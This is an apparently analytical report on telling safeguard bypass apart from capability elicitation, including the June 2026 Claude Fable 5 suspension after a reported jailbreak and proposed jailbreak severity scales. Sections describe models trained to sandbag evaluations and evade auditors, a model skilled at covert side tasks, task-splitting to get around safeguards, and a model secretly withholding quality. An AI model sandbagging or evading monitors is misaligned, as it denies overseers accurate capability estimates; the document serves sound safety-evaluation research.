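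The biology run included the training against refusals, so it can't show whether skill training alone would have weakened them. Such unintended weakening may be more common than the deliberate kind. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight policy, even well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training when they fine-tune it. A company that trains an open model on its own chemistry records may raise *c* on purpose and *a* without noticing. By the earlier definition, this is still a bypass in its effect, even though nobody intended one, because the model now gives help that its developer meant to withhold.

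A hazard estimate depends less on which change came first than on which combinations of changes people can realistically make. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) advises developers to consider a range of altered versions and treats worst-case fine-tuning tests as necessary before an open release. How far such tests must go is unsettled, because someone can always collect more data or build a better scaffold after the weights are released.

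### Harmless pieces of a harmful job

Safeguards usually assess requests one at a time, but the harm may lie in a project made up of many requests. If someone splits a forbidden job into questions that Larch would answer for anybody, *a* for the whole job rises from nearly 0 to nearly 1, even though *a* for each question was already close to 1 and every refusal and filter worked as designed.

Whether splitting a hazardous project into harmless questions counts as a bypass depends on what the developer meant to withhold. It is a bypass if the developer meant to withhold help with the whole project, but not if it meant to block only particular hazardous facts and none of the answers contained one. Developers' policies are rarely precise enough to settle this for every set of harmless questions.

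Splitting a job can also raise *c*. Many scaffolds break long jobs into steps because models do better that way, and a helpful-only model might benefit too. But a model that sees only one piece can't notice that the piece conflicts with another, and the user has to know enough to divide the job sensibly and combine the answers.

Cases are more complicated when a second model does part of the work. For example, a job might have five necessary steps, one of which Larch's safeguards always block. Larch would succeed at any step 90% of the time if it tried, and a weaker model without safeguards succeeds 40% of the time.

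| Who does the work | Chance that all five steps succeed |
|---|---|
| Larch with its safeguards on | 0% |
| The weaker model alone | 1% |
| Larch for four steps, the weaker model for the blocked one | 26% |
| Larch without safeguards | 59% |

For the weaker model, which never refuses, this is plain elicitation, since using Larch as a tool raises its chance of success from 1% to 26%. For Larch's developer, it looks more like a partial bypass, because Larch has done four-fifths of the kind of task the developer tried to keep it from doing. Both descriptions are accurate, so an incident report that names only one model will be incomplete.

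A strong model can contribute to a harmful task before the task begins. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning a weaker model on a strong model's harmless outputs can make the weaker model more capable of harmful tasks.

Testers sometimes avoid these questions by measuring the most that an attacker could get from a model. In their biology comparisons, Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only version of o3 for this, whether the attacker used a jailbreak or split a task into safe requests. This is sensible for jailbreaks, which mostly can only reduce accuracy. It's less certain for split tasks, because dividing the work well, or adding a second model with a skill that o3 lacks, could produce better results than o3 working alone.

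### Failing on purpose

All these cases rest on the assumption that a poor result reflects either a refusal or a lack of skill. That assumption fails when a model deliberately does badly in a test, which researchers call sandbagging, because its unwillingness looks like a lack of skill.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that Britain's AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic ran to see whether testers could detect models trained to underperform. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on certain tests unless they received a password. The other three had no such training, though the team gave some of them odd habits, such as piling up double negatives. A second team had 160 working hours to find the underperforming models by reading transcripts, varying the prompts and examining the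 models' internal activity. It judged one of the five models correctly, wrongly flagging the three that had not been trained to underperform and missing one of the two that had.

The undetected model had learned to copy the answers of a real, weaker model, so it made the mistakes an honest but less able system would make. One of the innocent models was a small public model padded with layers that did nothing. The testers expected a model of its padded size to be more capable, so they found its ordinary mistakes suspicious.

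In a second round, the testers could also train the models. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the full performance of the deliberately underperforming model they had missed, and later analysis showed that it would have done the same for the other one. But a demonstration also added 10 points to the science test score of a model that was not deliberately underperforming, and the testers still suspected it. They classified two of the five models correctly, while random guessing would have averaged 2.5.

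Training the models not to refuse had no effect on their hidden underperformance, so developers can't assume that a helpful-only model has an *a* near 1 in the formula. Taylor and colleagues even suggest that such training might cause the problem by teaching a model to stop refusing openly while it continues to hold back. A demonstration could also raise a model's score by more than the model had been hiding. On the one test where the second guilty model held back, the password raised its score by 13 points and a single demonstration raised it by about 35. A developer who treated the whole gain from the demonstration as sandbagging would overestimate it.

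The contest used only ten models, counting a practice round, and a single team of testers. The models that underperformed had also been trained directly to do so, with no plan or motive of their own. A model that chose to underperform through its own reasoning might be easier to catch, because the reasoning could reveal the choice, or harder, because the model could adapt.

Psychologists who suspect a patient of faking memory loss can check with a multiple-choice test. If each question has four options, someone who knows nothing scores about 25%. Someone who scores 5% must know the answers to avoid them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this on small language models that had been told to underperform, and they didn't avoid the right answers. A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), found that one of them, Llama-3-8B,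 mostly favoured a particular position in the list. If the right answers are spread evenly over the four positions, choosing the same position every time scores 25%, the same as guessing.

Another method is to change only what the model believes about the test. *Propensities Please* (2026) asks a model harmless questions with and without a note describing them as a dangerous-capability evaluation. A lower score with the note would show that the model is holding back. Equal scores would be less informative, because the model might be holding back both times and there is no independent measure of what it can do.

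Direct evidence about the current generation of models is reassuring but limited. Anthropic reports that its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no instances of sandbagging. It also reports that the model is among the most capable it has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

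Developers can also cause this confusion. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Claude Fable 5 at launch deliberately gave users weaker help with building highly capable AI and did not tell them. After developers and researchers objected, Anthropic began passing such requests to an Opus model instead. Before the change, an outsider who tested Fable 5 on this work would have recorded the safeguard's effect as a low *c*. Anyone who found a wording that restored full quality would have seemed to be improving a mediocre model.

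### A difference of kind or of degree?

The case that bypass and elicitation differ in kind rests on what each change does by itself. Removing refusals, however thoroughly, has no effect on a model that never refuses, as OpenAI found with its hacking tests. Better tools don't help a user whose answers a filter always blocks. One action can change both factors, but they remain distinct, just as a field's length and width remain distinct when a farmer extends both.

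People who think safeguard bypass and capability elicitation differ only in degree can point to how models work. Refusing a request and solving a problem are both learned behaviours, stored in the same weights and altered by the same training. Prompting and training also lie on a continuum, which runs from a written hint to a soft prompt (a set of numbers, learned in training, that is placed in front of the user's words), to a hundred changed parameters, to a training run that costs millions. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* notes that fine-tuning for a particular skill can adjust as little as a soft prompt does. Even a single answer can be ambiguous. If it leaves out a quantity, an evaluator can score it as a refusal of one step or as a poor attempt at the whole task.

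Most of this second argument concerns the line between elicitation and teaching. Methods ranging from a hint to an expensive training run can all change only *c*, and the difference between them does seem to be one of degree, with a wide gap in the cases that researchers have measured so far. Only the missing quantity and the deliberate failure cast doubt on the line between bypass and elicitation. They show that it can be very hard to find out which factor changed, not that the question has no answer. In the auditing contest, the testers couldn't tell a model that was holding back from one that was doing its best, but the team with the password could.

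## The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5: a bypass and a dispute over capability

In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 for all users worldwide for almost three weeks because of a reported bypass. Anthropic eventually accepted that researchers had bypassed one of the model's safeguards, but it disagreed with the US government about how much the bypass mattered. There was no accepted way to measure its significance.

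### From release to suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, one model with two sets of safeguards, on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), only a small number of trusted partners got Mythos, the less protected version, for defensive security work. The company considered Mythos better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Someone who got past all of Fable's safeguards would have had something close to Mythos, because a bypass reduces a strong model's accuracy only slightly, at least on short questions.

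Researchers at Amazon found a way past one of Fable's safeguards. Fable then identified software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Their report reached the US government within days of the launch. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also mentions researchers at several other companies. It gives as a reason for the suspension that Anthropic did not immediately fix the bypass and disable access to the model. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily.

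Anthropic received the government's order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The Commerce Department used export controls, which normally keep sensitive goods and technology from going abroad, to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the order covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) described this as apparently the first time Washington had forced a commercial AI product offline.

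### Was a safeguard passed, and did it matter?

The dispute mixed together two questions: whether the researchers got help that Anthropic had meant to block, and whether that help included any skill they could not have got elsewhere. A yes to the first doesn't imply a yes to the second, just as Larch's toxin answer could be a real bypass and still contain only textbook information.

Officials published little about either question. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the government had offered only "verbal evidence" of a bypass. CNAS reports that the administration attributed the finding to a "highly credible trusted partner". According to Bove, the administration said it feared that hostile actors might get past the models' guardrails. Those guardrails were the main difference between Fable and Mythos, so the fear was in effect that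 anyone with a Fable subscription could gain Mythos-level hacking skill.

That fear is reasonable about bypasses of Fable in general, but it isn't evidence of what this one unlocked, and the officials' later remarks don't provide any. When the model returned, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a post that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). He said the purpose was to ensure "alignment across the US Government" and strengthen American leadership in AI.

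Anthropic mostly answered the second question. On the day of the order, it described the vulnerabilities shown in the demonstration as few, minor and already known, and reported that other public models could find them without any bypass. By 30 June, it had tested this further and found that several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could also reproduce the one exploit demonstration. It named eight of these models, including Haiku 4.5, the small model that lost a third of its accuracy in the company's own study of bypasses.

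If Haiku 4.5 can produce the demonstration, no attacker needed Fable for it. But Anthropic published no success rates, and "could" might describe a model that succeeds every time or one that succeeds once in 50 attempts. Anthropic's two posts also don't give enough detail to tell whether the weaker models found the flaw themselves or confirmed it after someone pointed them to the right file, which is much easier in a large program.

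Outside comment on the Amazon report is available only at second hand. Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says that Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty programme, talked on a security podcast about reviewing parts of the report. The article mentions her alongside Anthropic's description of the behaviour as routine defensive work, which suggests that she agrees with it. Her partial review is useful, but it doesn't replace an independent run of the same tests.

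On the first question, Anthropic conceded a bypass but called it a borderline case. In its view, the researchers had bypassed only the classifiers' safety margin, which blocks requests that are probably harmless. If so, the bypass was minor, but it still meets the definition used here because Anthropic blocked those requests on purpose.

After the model's return, Anthropic published a list that places exploit development among the "high-risk dual use" activities, which Fable 5 is supposed to block even though security professionals do them every day. This makes the exploit demonstration look a little less borderline, since it seems to fit the category in type, if not in difficulty.

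The list classifies searches for vulnerabilities by what other widely available models can do. Fable should block searches for vulnerabilities that those models can't easily find. Searches for the ones they can find are low-risk, and Anthropic would mostly prefer to allow them. What the company means to withhold therefore depends partly on what its competitors sell. An answer that counts as a bypass in June could be acceptable by December because other models have improved, even if Fable hasn't changed. So for vulnerability searches, nobody can fully settle the first question without some answer to the second.

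The published evidence favors Anthropic's position on the outputs in the Amazon report. Neither side has published enough to show what else someone could have obtained with the same bypass.

### How the models came back

Mythos 5, the less protected model, returned first. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore it for selected organisations, and Lutnick wrote to the company that the negotiations had brought "significant progress", according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Bove puts the number of organisations at more than 100, made up of American companies and federal agencies. This order suggests that officials worried less that the capability existed than about who could use it.

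Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, examined the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

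CAISI's reported verdict and the repair both concerned safeguards. The new classifier made Fable less likely to provide one kind of help (*a* in the earlier formula) but didn't change the model's skill at it (*c*). The return of Fable 5 therefore doesn't show that officials had accepted Anthropic's argument about capability. They may only have been satisfied that the known bypass was blocked.

### A scale for the severity of a bypass

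Anthropic concluded that developers had no agreed standard for deciding which bypasses to fix first, and that governments had none for deciding when to act. It began drafting one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS), with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The idea comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws in ordinary software from 0 to 10.

The draft Anthropic published has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A grader scores the bypass on four axes.

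| Axis | What it measures | Scores low | Scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many different ones |
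| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is already public |

The first and third axes involve different kinds of expertise. Capability gain depends on whether the output would help someone who already knows how to attack computers, while ease of weaponization depends on how skilled the attacker must be at working with language models. A bypass that only a very skilled prompter can reproduce might still help a professional hacker a great deal.

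The draft's rating of capability gain also depends on the quality of the output. If a bypassed model reports 50 possible flaws and only two are real, the rating is lower because the attacker still needs the expertise to pick out the real ones.

The grader adds up the four scores to get a provisional level. Anthropic allows graders to raise that level at their discretion but never to lower it. They might raise it for a bypass that is narrow and unreliable but has led to the discovery of a new, critical flaw in widely used software, for one that will take a long time to fix, or for one that becomes much worse when combined with other known bypasses.

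If the capability gain is zero, the other scores are not added and the bypass rates CJS-0, however broad, easy and well known it is. If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, the findings in the Amazon report would presumably get that rating.

Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. It was in Log4j, a component that a vast number of Java programs use to keep logs. Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found the flaw that month. If someone had bypassed a model's safeguards then and got it to discover the flaw, the bypass would have given an attacker something valuable and would rate as severe. If someone did the same with a present-day model, the bypass would rate CJS-0 even though the model did the same thing, because the flaw is now famous and every scanner detects it, so the attacker would gain nothing.

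### Gain over existing tools

"Capability gain" on this scale means the uplift that an attacker gets from the bypassed model, not a gain in the model's own skill. The bypass in the Log4Shell example doesn't improve the model.

Once its safeguards were bypassed, Larch succeeded 20% of the time in a basic set-up and 55% of the time in a strong one. How much an attacker gains depends on the success rate of the best tool already available.

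| Best existing tool succeeds | Gain from bypassed Larch, basic set-up (20%) | Gain from bypassed Larch, strong set-up (55%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the time | 15 points | 50 points |
| 20% of the time | 0 | 35 points |
| 60% of the time | 0 | 0 |

Larch's skill in each set-up is constant, and so is the tenfold effect of the bypass. The gain still varies from 50 points to nothing. (A fair comparison would give the rival tool the same time, money and scaffold as Larch.)

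In the middle row, a grader who tried the bypass only in the basic set-up would find no gain, stop scoring and record CJS-0, but an attacker with a better scaffold would get 35 points from the same bypass. Elicitation therefore affects the severity of a bypass, and a rating means little unless the grader reports the set-up used.

Resilient Cyber makes the related criticism that the four axes leave out where the model runs and what it can access. A bypass that is a nuisance in a customer-service chatbot is an emergency in an agent that can change a company's live systems. Years of experience with CVSS suggest this omission is serious. The article cites research which found that organisations measuring risk by CVSS severity alone did no better than if they had picked flaws to fix at random, and notes that the US government has dropped CVSS as the basis for its own repair deadlines. Most organisations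 never adjusted CVSS scores to their own circumstances, which weakens the usual answer that they can do so.

The scale that CNAS proposed on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, covers part of this gap. It also has four axes, three of which roughly correspond to Anthropic's: universality (how many kinds of request the bypass works on), unlocks (how dangerous the resulting content is, given what is already available) and diffusion (how many people can obtain or reproduce the bypass). The fourth, depth, is whether the bypass works only in a single exchange, through a whole conversation, or during a long task that the model carries out as an agent. Depth deserves its own axis because Zhu and colleagues found that a bypass can leave quiz scores nearly intact and still ruin the model's performance over a long task.

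### A developer grading its own case

Anthropic was defending a product with hundreds of millions of users when it argued that the Amazon findings were minor and, as Bove points out, was preparing to sell shares to the public. It also chose the models for the comparison, ran the tests and decided how much to publish. A scale doesn't remove this conflict of interest if the developer also assigns the scores, and capability gain is the axis that requires the most judgement and the one that can end the scoring.

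Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* that developers have a standing incentive to understate severity because they like to advertise how well their models withstand outside attack. Both have reported bypasses to developers. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models before release, and says that companies listen to its findings but dispute their severity and set their own timetable for repairs. Outside testers also have an interest in this argument, but the incentive is real. Resilient Cyber adds that a scale owned by the companies whose models it grades will face the same credibility questions as one that software vendors maintained for their own flaws.

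Some features of the draft make abuse harder. Graders can't argue a provisional score down, and because the criteria are public, outsiders can use them to challenge a grade. Amazon, whose researchers found the bypass, took part in reviewing the evidence and drafting the scale. Anthropic has also opened a channel for reporting cyber bypasses of Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call it much more transparent than usual, because anyone can use it without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish the finding once the timing is coordinated, and report it to other affected companies.

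They support the scale but want someone else to make the final decision on grades. In the short term, a researcher who disagreed with a grade could appeal to an independent expert. Later, a clearinghouse would receive reports, grade them and coordinate repairs across companies, much as a centre at the Software Engineering Institute has done for ordinary software flaws since 1988. CNAS would give the job to CAISI and the National Security Agency, which would reproduce each bypass, try variants of it and test it on other companies' models.

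A government grader would be independent of the developer, but outsiders might not be able to check its work either. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that in August the White House announced its own framework for evaluating the capabilities of the most advanced models but decided not to release it publicly.

For a case like Fable 5, a modest remedy such as independent testing might be enough. The central claim was that eight named models, most of them on public sale, could reproduce a single demonstration. An independent laboratory with a copy of the Amazon report could probably have checked that within days and published the success rates without revealing the technique.

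### A baseline that keeps rising

Comparing a bypassed model with existing tools has a weakness even if everyone involved is honest. Suppose the best available model succeeds at a certain kind of break-in 20% of the time. Each new model, once bypassed, succeeds 10 percentage points more often than the last, and then counts as an existing tool when the next model is judged. After six releases the success rate is 80%. If a gain of 10 points counts as low, every bypass will have been rated low, although attackers now succeed four times as often as at the start. Wallace and colleagues gave the same warning about judging each open-weight release against the ones before it.

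Weak safeguards on other models can also raise the baseline. In July, FAR.AI tested four leading models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) and found that Fable 5's safeguards held, while two competitors' safeguards could each be broken for under $300. If a cheaply bypassed competitor counts as an existing tool, one company's weak safeguards lower the severity of a bypass at another. Anthropic didn't need that assumption in the Fable case, because it reported that the other models found the flaws without a bypass.

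Defenders of the comparison can reply that a severity rating is for deciding what to fix first. If attackers can already succeed 70% of the time by other means, closing a bypass that lets them succeed 80% of the time protects people less than it would if the alternative worked only 20% of the time. If the scale ignored this baseline, engineers would have to treat a model's rediscovery of a known vulnerability such as Log4Shell as an emergency.

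This reply seems right about repairs. But it doesn't help someone who wants to know how dangerous models have become overall, and a long series of low ratings could easily mislead them. A developer could avoid this by publishing a second figure that compares the bypassed model with the tools available on a fixed date, such as the end of 2025. In the example, the second figure would climb from 10 points to 60 over the six releases while the first stayed at 10. Even small increases need watching, because any one of them might make an attack feasible.

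The Log4Shell example also combines two changes with opposite effects on safety, since attackers can now find the flaw easily but defenders have had years to repair it. If every cheap model could find a flaw that nobody had yet repaired, a bypass that revealed it would still score zero for capability gain. That may be the correct rating for the bypass, since blocking it would stop nobody, but a CJS-0 rating would not mean the flaw itself was harmless.

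### A mild demonstration of a broad bypass

A researcher who discovers a serious bypass has good reasons to demonstrate it on minor, known vulnerabilities, because these are safer to write about and easier to share with a company or a government. A responsible researcher would therefore probably report such vulnerabilities whether the bypass was narrow or broad.

Anthropic's comparison with weaker models can't distinguish between these two possibilities. Every model passed the exploit demonstration, so the test was too easy to reveal more than very little about the limits of a strong model. The result supports the claim that these outputs gave attackers nothing new, but it doesn't show that the same technique would have failed on flaws that only Mythos can find.

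The zero-gain rule makes this worse. A grader who judges capability gain by the outputs in the report would rate a bypass that opened up all of Fable's skills CJS-0 if its discoverer had demonstrated it on Log4Shell, because scoring would stop before anyone considered its breadth. The draft lets graders raise a level at their discretion, but it is unclear whether they can still do so once scoring has stopped.

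A defender of the scale would answer that the first axis measures what the bypass unblocks, not what its discoverer demonstrated, so a grader has to try harder tasks before giving a zero. Anthropic was unusually well placed to do this because Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Its testers could have run Fable, with the bypass, on tasks that Mythos completes and weaker models don't. Completing none of them would have shown that the bypass was narrow, while completing most would have shown that officials were right to worry. Anthropic concluded that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but its post describes only the comparison with weaker models on the flaws in the report.

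Other evidence on breadth is mixed. Anthropic stated on 12 June that none of the internal and external testers, who had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, had found a universal jailbreak, one that unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. It repeated the claim on 30 June. But according to CNAS, the test record for Fable 5 also reports that Britain's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days. Both statements can be true if the institute's method worked on only some kinds of request. Still, the institute's result shows that a skilled team could bypass the safeguards, and that a method's breadth needs to be tested rather than inferred from a mild example.

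Repairs to the safeguards complicate such a test. The new classifier stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time, which is good for users, but a classifier trained on one description of a bypass may miss similar ones. To learn how broad the original bypass was, a grader has to test it against the old safeguards and its variants against the new ones.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

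In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own CVSS-style rating system. It grades bypasses by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, according to Ferreira's (2026) Tom's Hardware article, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. These criteria closely resemble the first three axes of Anthropic's draft. The article's headline doesn't mention the fourth axis, discoverability, although a rating for ease of deployment could cover it.

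The clearest change is who is proposing the scale. Anthropic's draft came from one developer and its partners, a few weeks after a government had shut down that developer's product. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that the Forum's members include Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google DeepMind as well as Anthropic. Competitors bound by the same rules have some reason to object if one of them writes a rule that suits only itself, but less reason to object to a rule that suits them all. The Forum's sponsorship therefore only partly answers the complaint that companies are grading themselves.

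A scale that keeps capability gain as a criterion also needs a baseline to measure it against, and the industry hadn't yet agreed on one. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question and suggested that companies might benefit from harmonising their practices. The choice alone could decide a case like Fable 5. A developer that compared the Amazon demonstration only with conventional security scanners might find a gain, while one that also counted every AI model on the market would find none.

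## How confusing the two distorts hazard estimates made before release

Suppose Larch's developer decided in advance to treat a model as dangerous if it can complete a certain hazardous task at least 30% of the time. Of the four success rates in the earlier table (2%, 5.5%, 20% and 55%), only the 55% rate, measured with safeguards off and a strong set-up, crosses the threshold. If the developer ran just one of the other three tests, it would conclude that Larch was not dangerous, even if it ran the test carefully.

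The three lower results give a rough estimate of the fourth, with good tools and safeguards off. If better tools raise the success rate from 2% to 5.5% with safeguards on, and the same multiple applies with safeguards off, then 20% becomes 20 × 5.5 / 2 = 55%. But this estimate is unreliable because the success rates with safeguards on are so low. In 200 runs of each safeguarded test, Larch would succeed about 4 times with basic tools and 11 times with good ones. If chance changed those counts to 6 and 9, the estimate would drop to 30%, right at the threshold.

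### Errors in the tests themselves

Mistaking refusal for inability produces the largest error, an estimate of 2% instead of 55%. Larch declines nine requests in ten, and the tester marks each refusal as a failure, so Larch appears barely able to do the task. A developer that believes this may decide it needs no filter, or may publish the weights, after which anyone can remove the refusals. A tester who scored refusals this way would have completely misjudged the largest coding model that Carleo and colleagues studied. Testers can mostly avoid the problem by counting refusals separately from failed attempts.

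Removing the refusals and then testing with weak tools is a harder error to notice, because the developer has followed half of the standard advice. Larch scores 20%, comfortably below the threshold, and the transcripts show it trying to complete the tasks but running out of tokens or losing track of what it has already tried. These failures look like the limits of the model. One way to check is to raise the token budget. If the score is still rising at the largest budget the developer can run, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

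The jailbreak tax, the loss of answer quality caused by a bypass, would have to exceed 45% (1 − 30/55) to bring Larch below 30%, so a developer could not get there from a correct figure of 55% just by arguing that attackers would need a bypass. The average tax on Opus 4.6 at maximum effort, just under 8%, would leave Larch at about 51%. In the preliminary experiment with a research agent, the average loss of 40% would leave it at 33%, and the loss from the mildest cipher would leave it at 54%. The average is the wrong amount to subtract because attackers can choose their method. Someone who steals the weights and removes the refusals may lose almost no answer quality.

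### Errors in reading what happens later

Six weeks after release, a user finds a wording that gets Larch to attempt the hazardous task every time, and it succeeds 20% of the time with basic tools. The developer had already measured the same success rate in the same set-up with safeguards off, so its estimate of Larch's skill was right. Its estimate of the safeguards failed. It had put the chance that a request would get a real attempt past them at 10%, and that chance is now close to 100% for anyone who knows the wording. Commentators who remember the 2% figure wrongly conclude that the developer underestimated Larch's skill tenfold.

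Confusing the two leads developers to fix the wrong problem. A developer that thinks it misjudged Larch's skill will spend weeks on better capability tests while the user's wording still bypasses the safeguards. It should first compare the bypassed model's score with the helpful-only model's score in the same set-up. If the bypassed model did much better, say 40% against 20%, something was wrong with the capability test after all. The helpful-only model may have performed below its ability, or the user's wording may have improved the answers as well as unblocking them.

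The reverse mistake is to treat a gain in skill as a safeguard failure. After the consultant's weekend with Larch, the developer might add a filter for network intrusion and record the matter as fixed. The filter may well be a good idea, but the old finding that Larch can't get through the network stays on record, and the testers will probably use the same weak set-up on the next model. Palisade's researchers didn't bypass any safeguards when they entered GPT-5 in hacking contests, so stricter refusals would not have made OpenAI's earlier tests more informative.

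A developer that watches only for bypasses can also miss the effect of good tools spreading. If these tools become so common that everyone has the strong set-up, attackers' success rate against fully working safeguards rises from 2% to 5.5% without any new bypass for the developer to investigate.

### Publishing both results

Outsiders can't catch most of these errors unless a developer publishes both pre-mitigation results, from a model that refuses nothing, and post-mitigation results, from the model with its safeguards in place. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) surveyed company disclosures up to March 2025 and found that few companies published both.

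OpenAI did best in the survey because its test record for the o1 model gave figures for both versions. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 and stated whether they crossed its thresholds, but it didn't publish results with safeguards on or define how low "low-refusal" was. Google reported only on the safeguarded version of Gemini 1.5 and noted that refusals had become more frequent, without giving a rate. At the time, Google let customers fine-tune the model on any data, so they could easily remove the refusals.

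Meta published only one sentence about its weapons tests on Llama 3.1, which reported no meaningful uplift and left unclear which version Meta had tested. In its hacking tests, models that Meta described as running "without guardrails" still refused some requests, and those refusals could easily be mistaken for inability. DeepSeek published no safety tests for its V3 model, and Alibaba published only a brief check of how often Qwen-2 complied with harmful requests. Outside evaluators, including METR and Britain's AI Security Institute, had mostly worked with safeguarded models.

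These disclosures concern models from 2024, and practice has improved since. Anthropic, for instance, now gives some outside evaluators a version without safety training.

Bowen and colleagues also ran both kinds of test on four models. They had no helpful-only versions, so they estimated skill with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, which the models almost never refused. To measure compliance, they had GPT-4o turn the questions into open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a classifier judged unsafe.

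| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Unsafe requests the model complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

GPT-4o and o1 had about the same chemistry knowledge, but GPT-4o was several times as likely to provide it. An estimate based only on knowledge would have treated them alike, and one based only on how readily they provided it would have grouped o1 with the two less knowledgeable models.

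The paper includes a decision table for such results.

| | The model reliably refuses | The model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous skill found** | Probably safe to offer online or as open weights | May be safe to release, but needs stronger safeguards before a more capable successor |
| **Dangerous skill found** | May be safe online with restrictions; no access to the weights, and highly reliable safeguards before customers can fine-tune it | No release of any kind until safeguards are stronger |

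Where a model falls depends on the thresholds. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a later summary, uses 60% accuracy and 20% compliance and describes both figures as arbitrary. These thresholds put GPT-4o in the bottom right cell, o1 in the bottom left, and the other two in the top left. If the accuracy threshold were 80%, all four would be in the top row, and GPT-4o's compliance would become a warning about its successor.

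With only 39 requests, the gap between 15% and 20% compliance is about two answers. The requests were also direct, so a low compliance rate shows that a model declines when someone simply asks, but it is little evidence of whether the model would resist a bypass.

A bigger limitation is that the comparison varies the safeguards but not the tools. If Larch's developer tested it both ways in the basic set-up, Larch would fall in the top left cell, with a 20% success rate and a 90% refusal rate. The developer could then publish the weights, and the consultant's tools would raise Larch's success rate to 55%. Bowen and colleagues warn that a capability test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, and they say a pre-mitigation model should ideally show its full capabilities. That warning matters most in the top left cell, because nobody can recall published weights.

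Some safety researchers would object that a developer who can show that a model lacks dangerous skill need not also show that it refuses, and vice versa. Bowen and colleagues reply that the second test helps with planning. Refusal rates on a harmless model indicate whether the safeguards will be ready for a dangerous one, and skill measurements on a well-guarded model indicate what happens if the safeguards fail. The objection seems right about a single release decision when the argument the developer relies on is secure, but an argument from lack of skill is only as secure as the elicitation behind it.

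### A stand-in for the attacker

Redwood Research defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that yields an upper bound on how badly a model could score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. For Larch, the developer would choose a measure, such as successful break-ins per month, build a similar but safe task (the practice network), get the best performance it could on that task, and work out what the result implied for real networks. A weak set-up would keep the developer from getting the model's best performance, and a practice network that is easier or harder than a real one would distort the estimate for real networks.

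To get an upper bound, the developer needs testers at least as capable as the attackers they stand in for. Redwood's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors. They likely outnumber the lone terrorists using the model, and each is probably more skilled, so a lone terrorist probably can't get anything out of the model that the contractors can't. The comparison is much less reassuring if the attacker is a state with its own laboratory.

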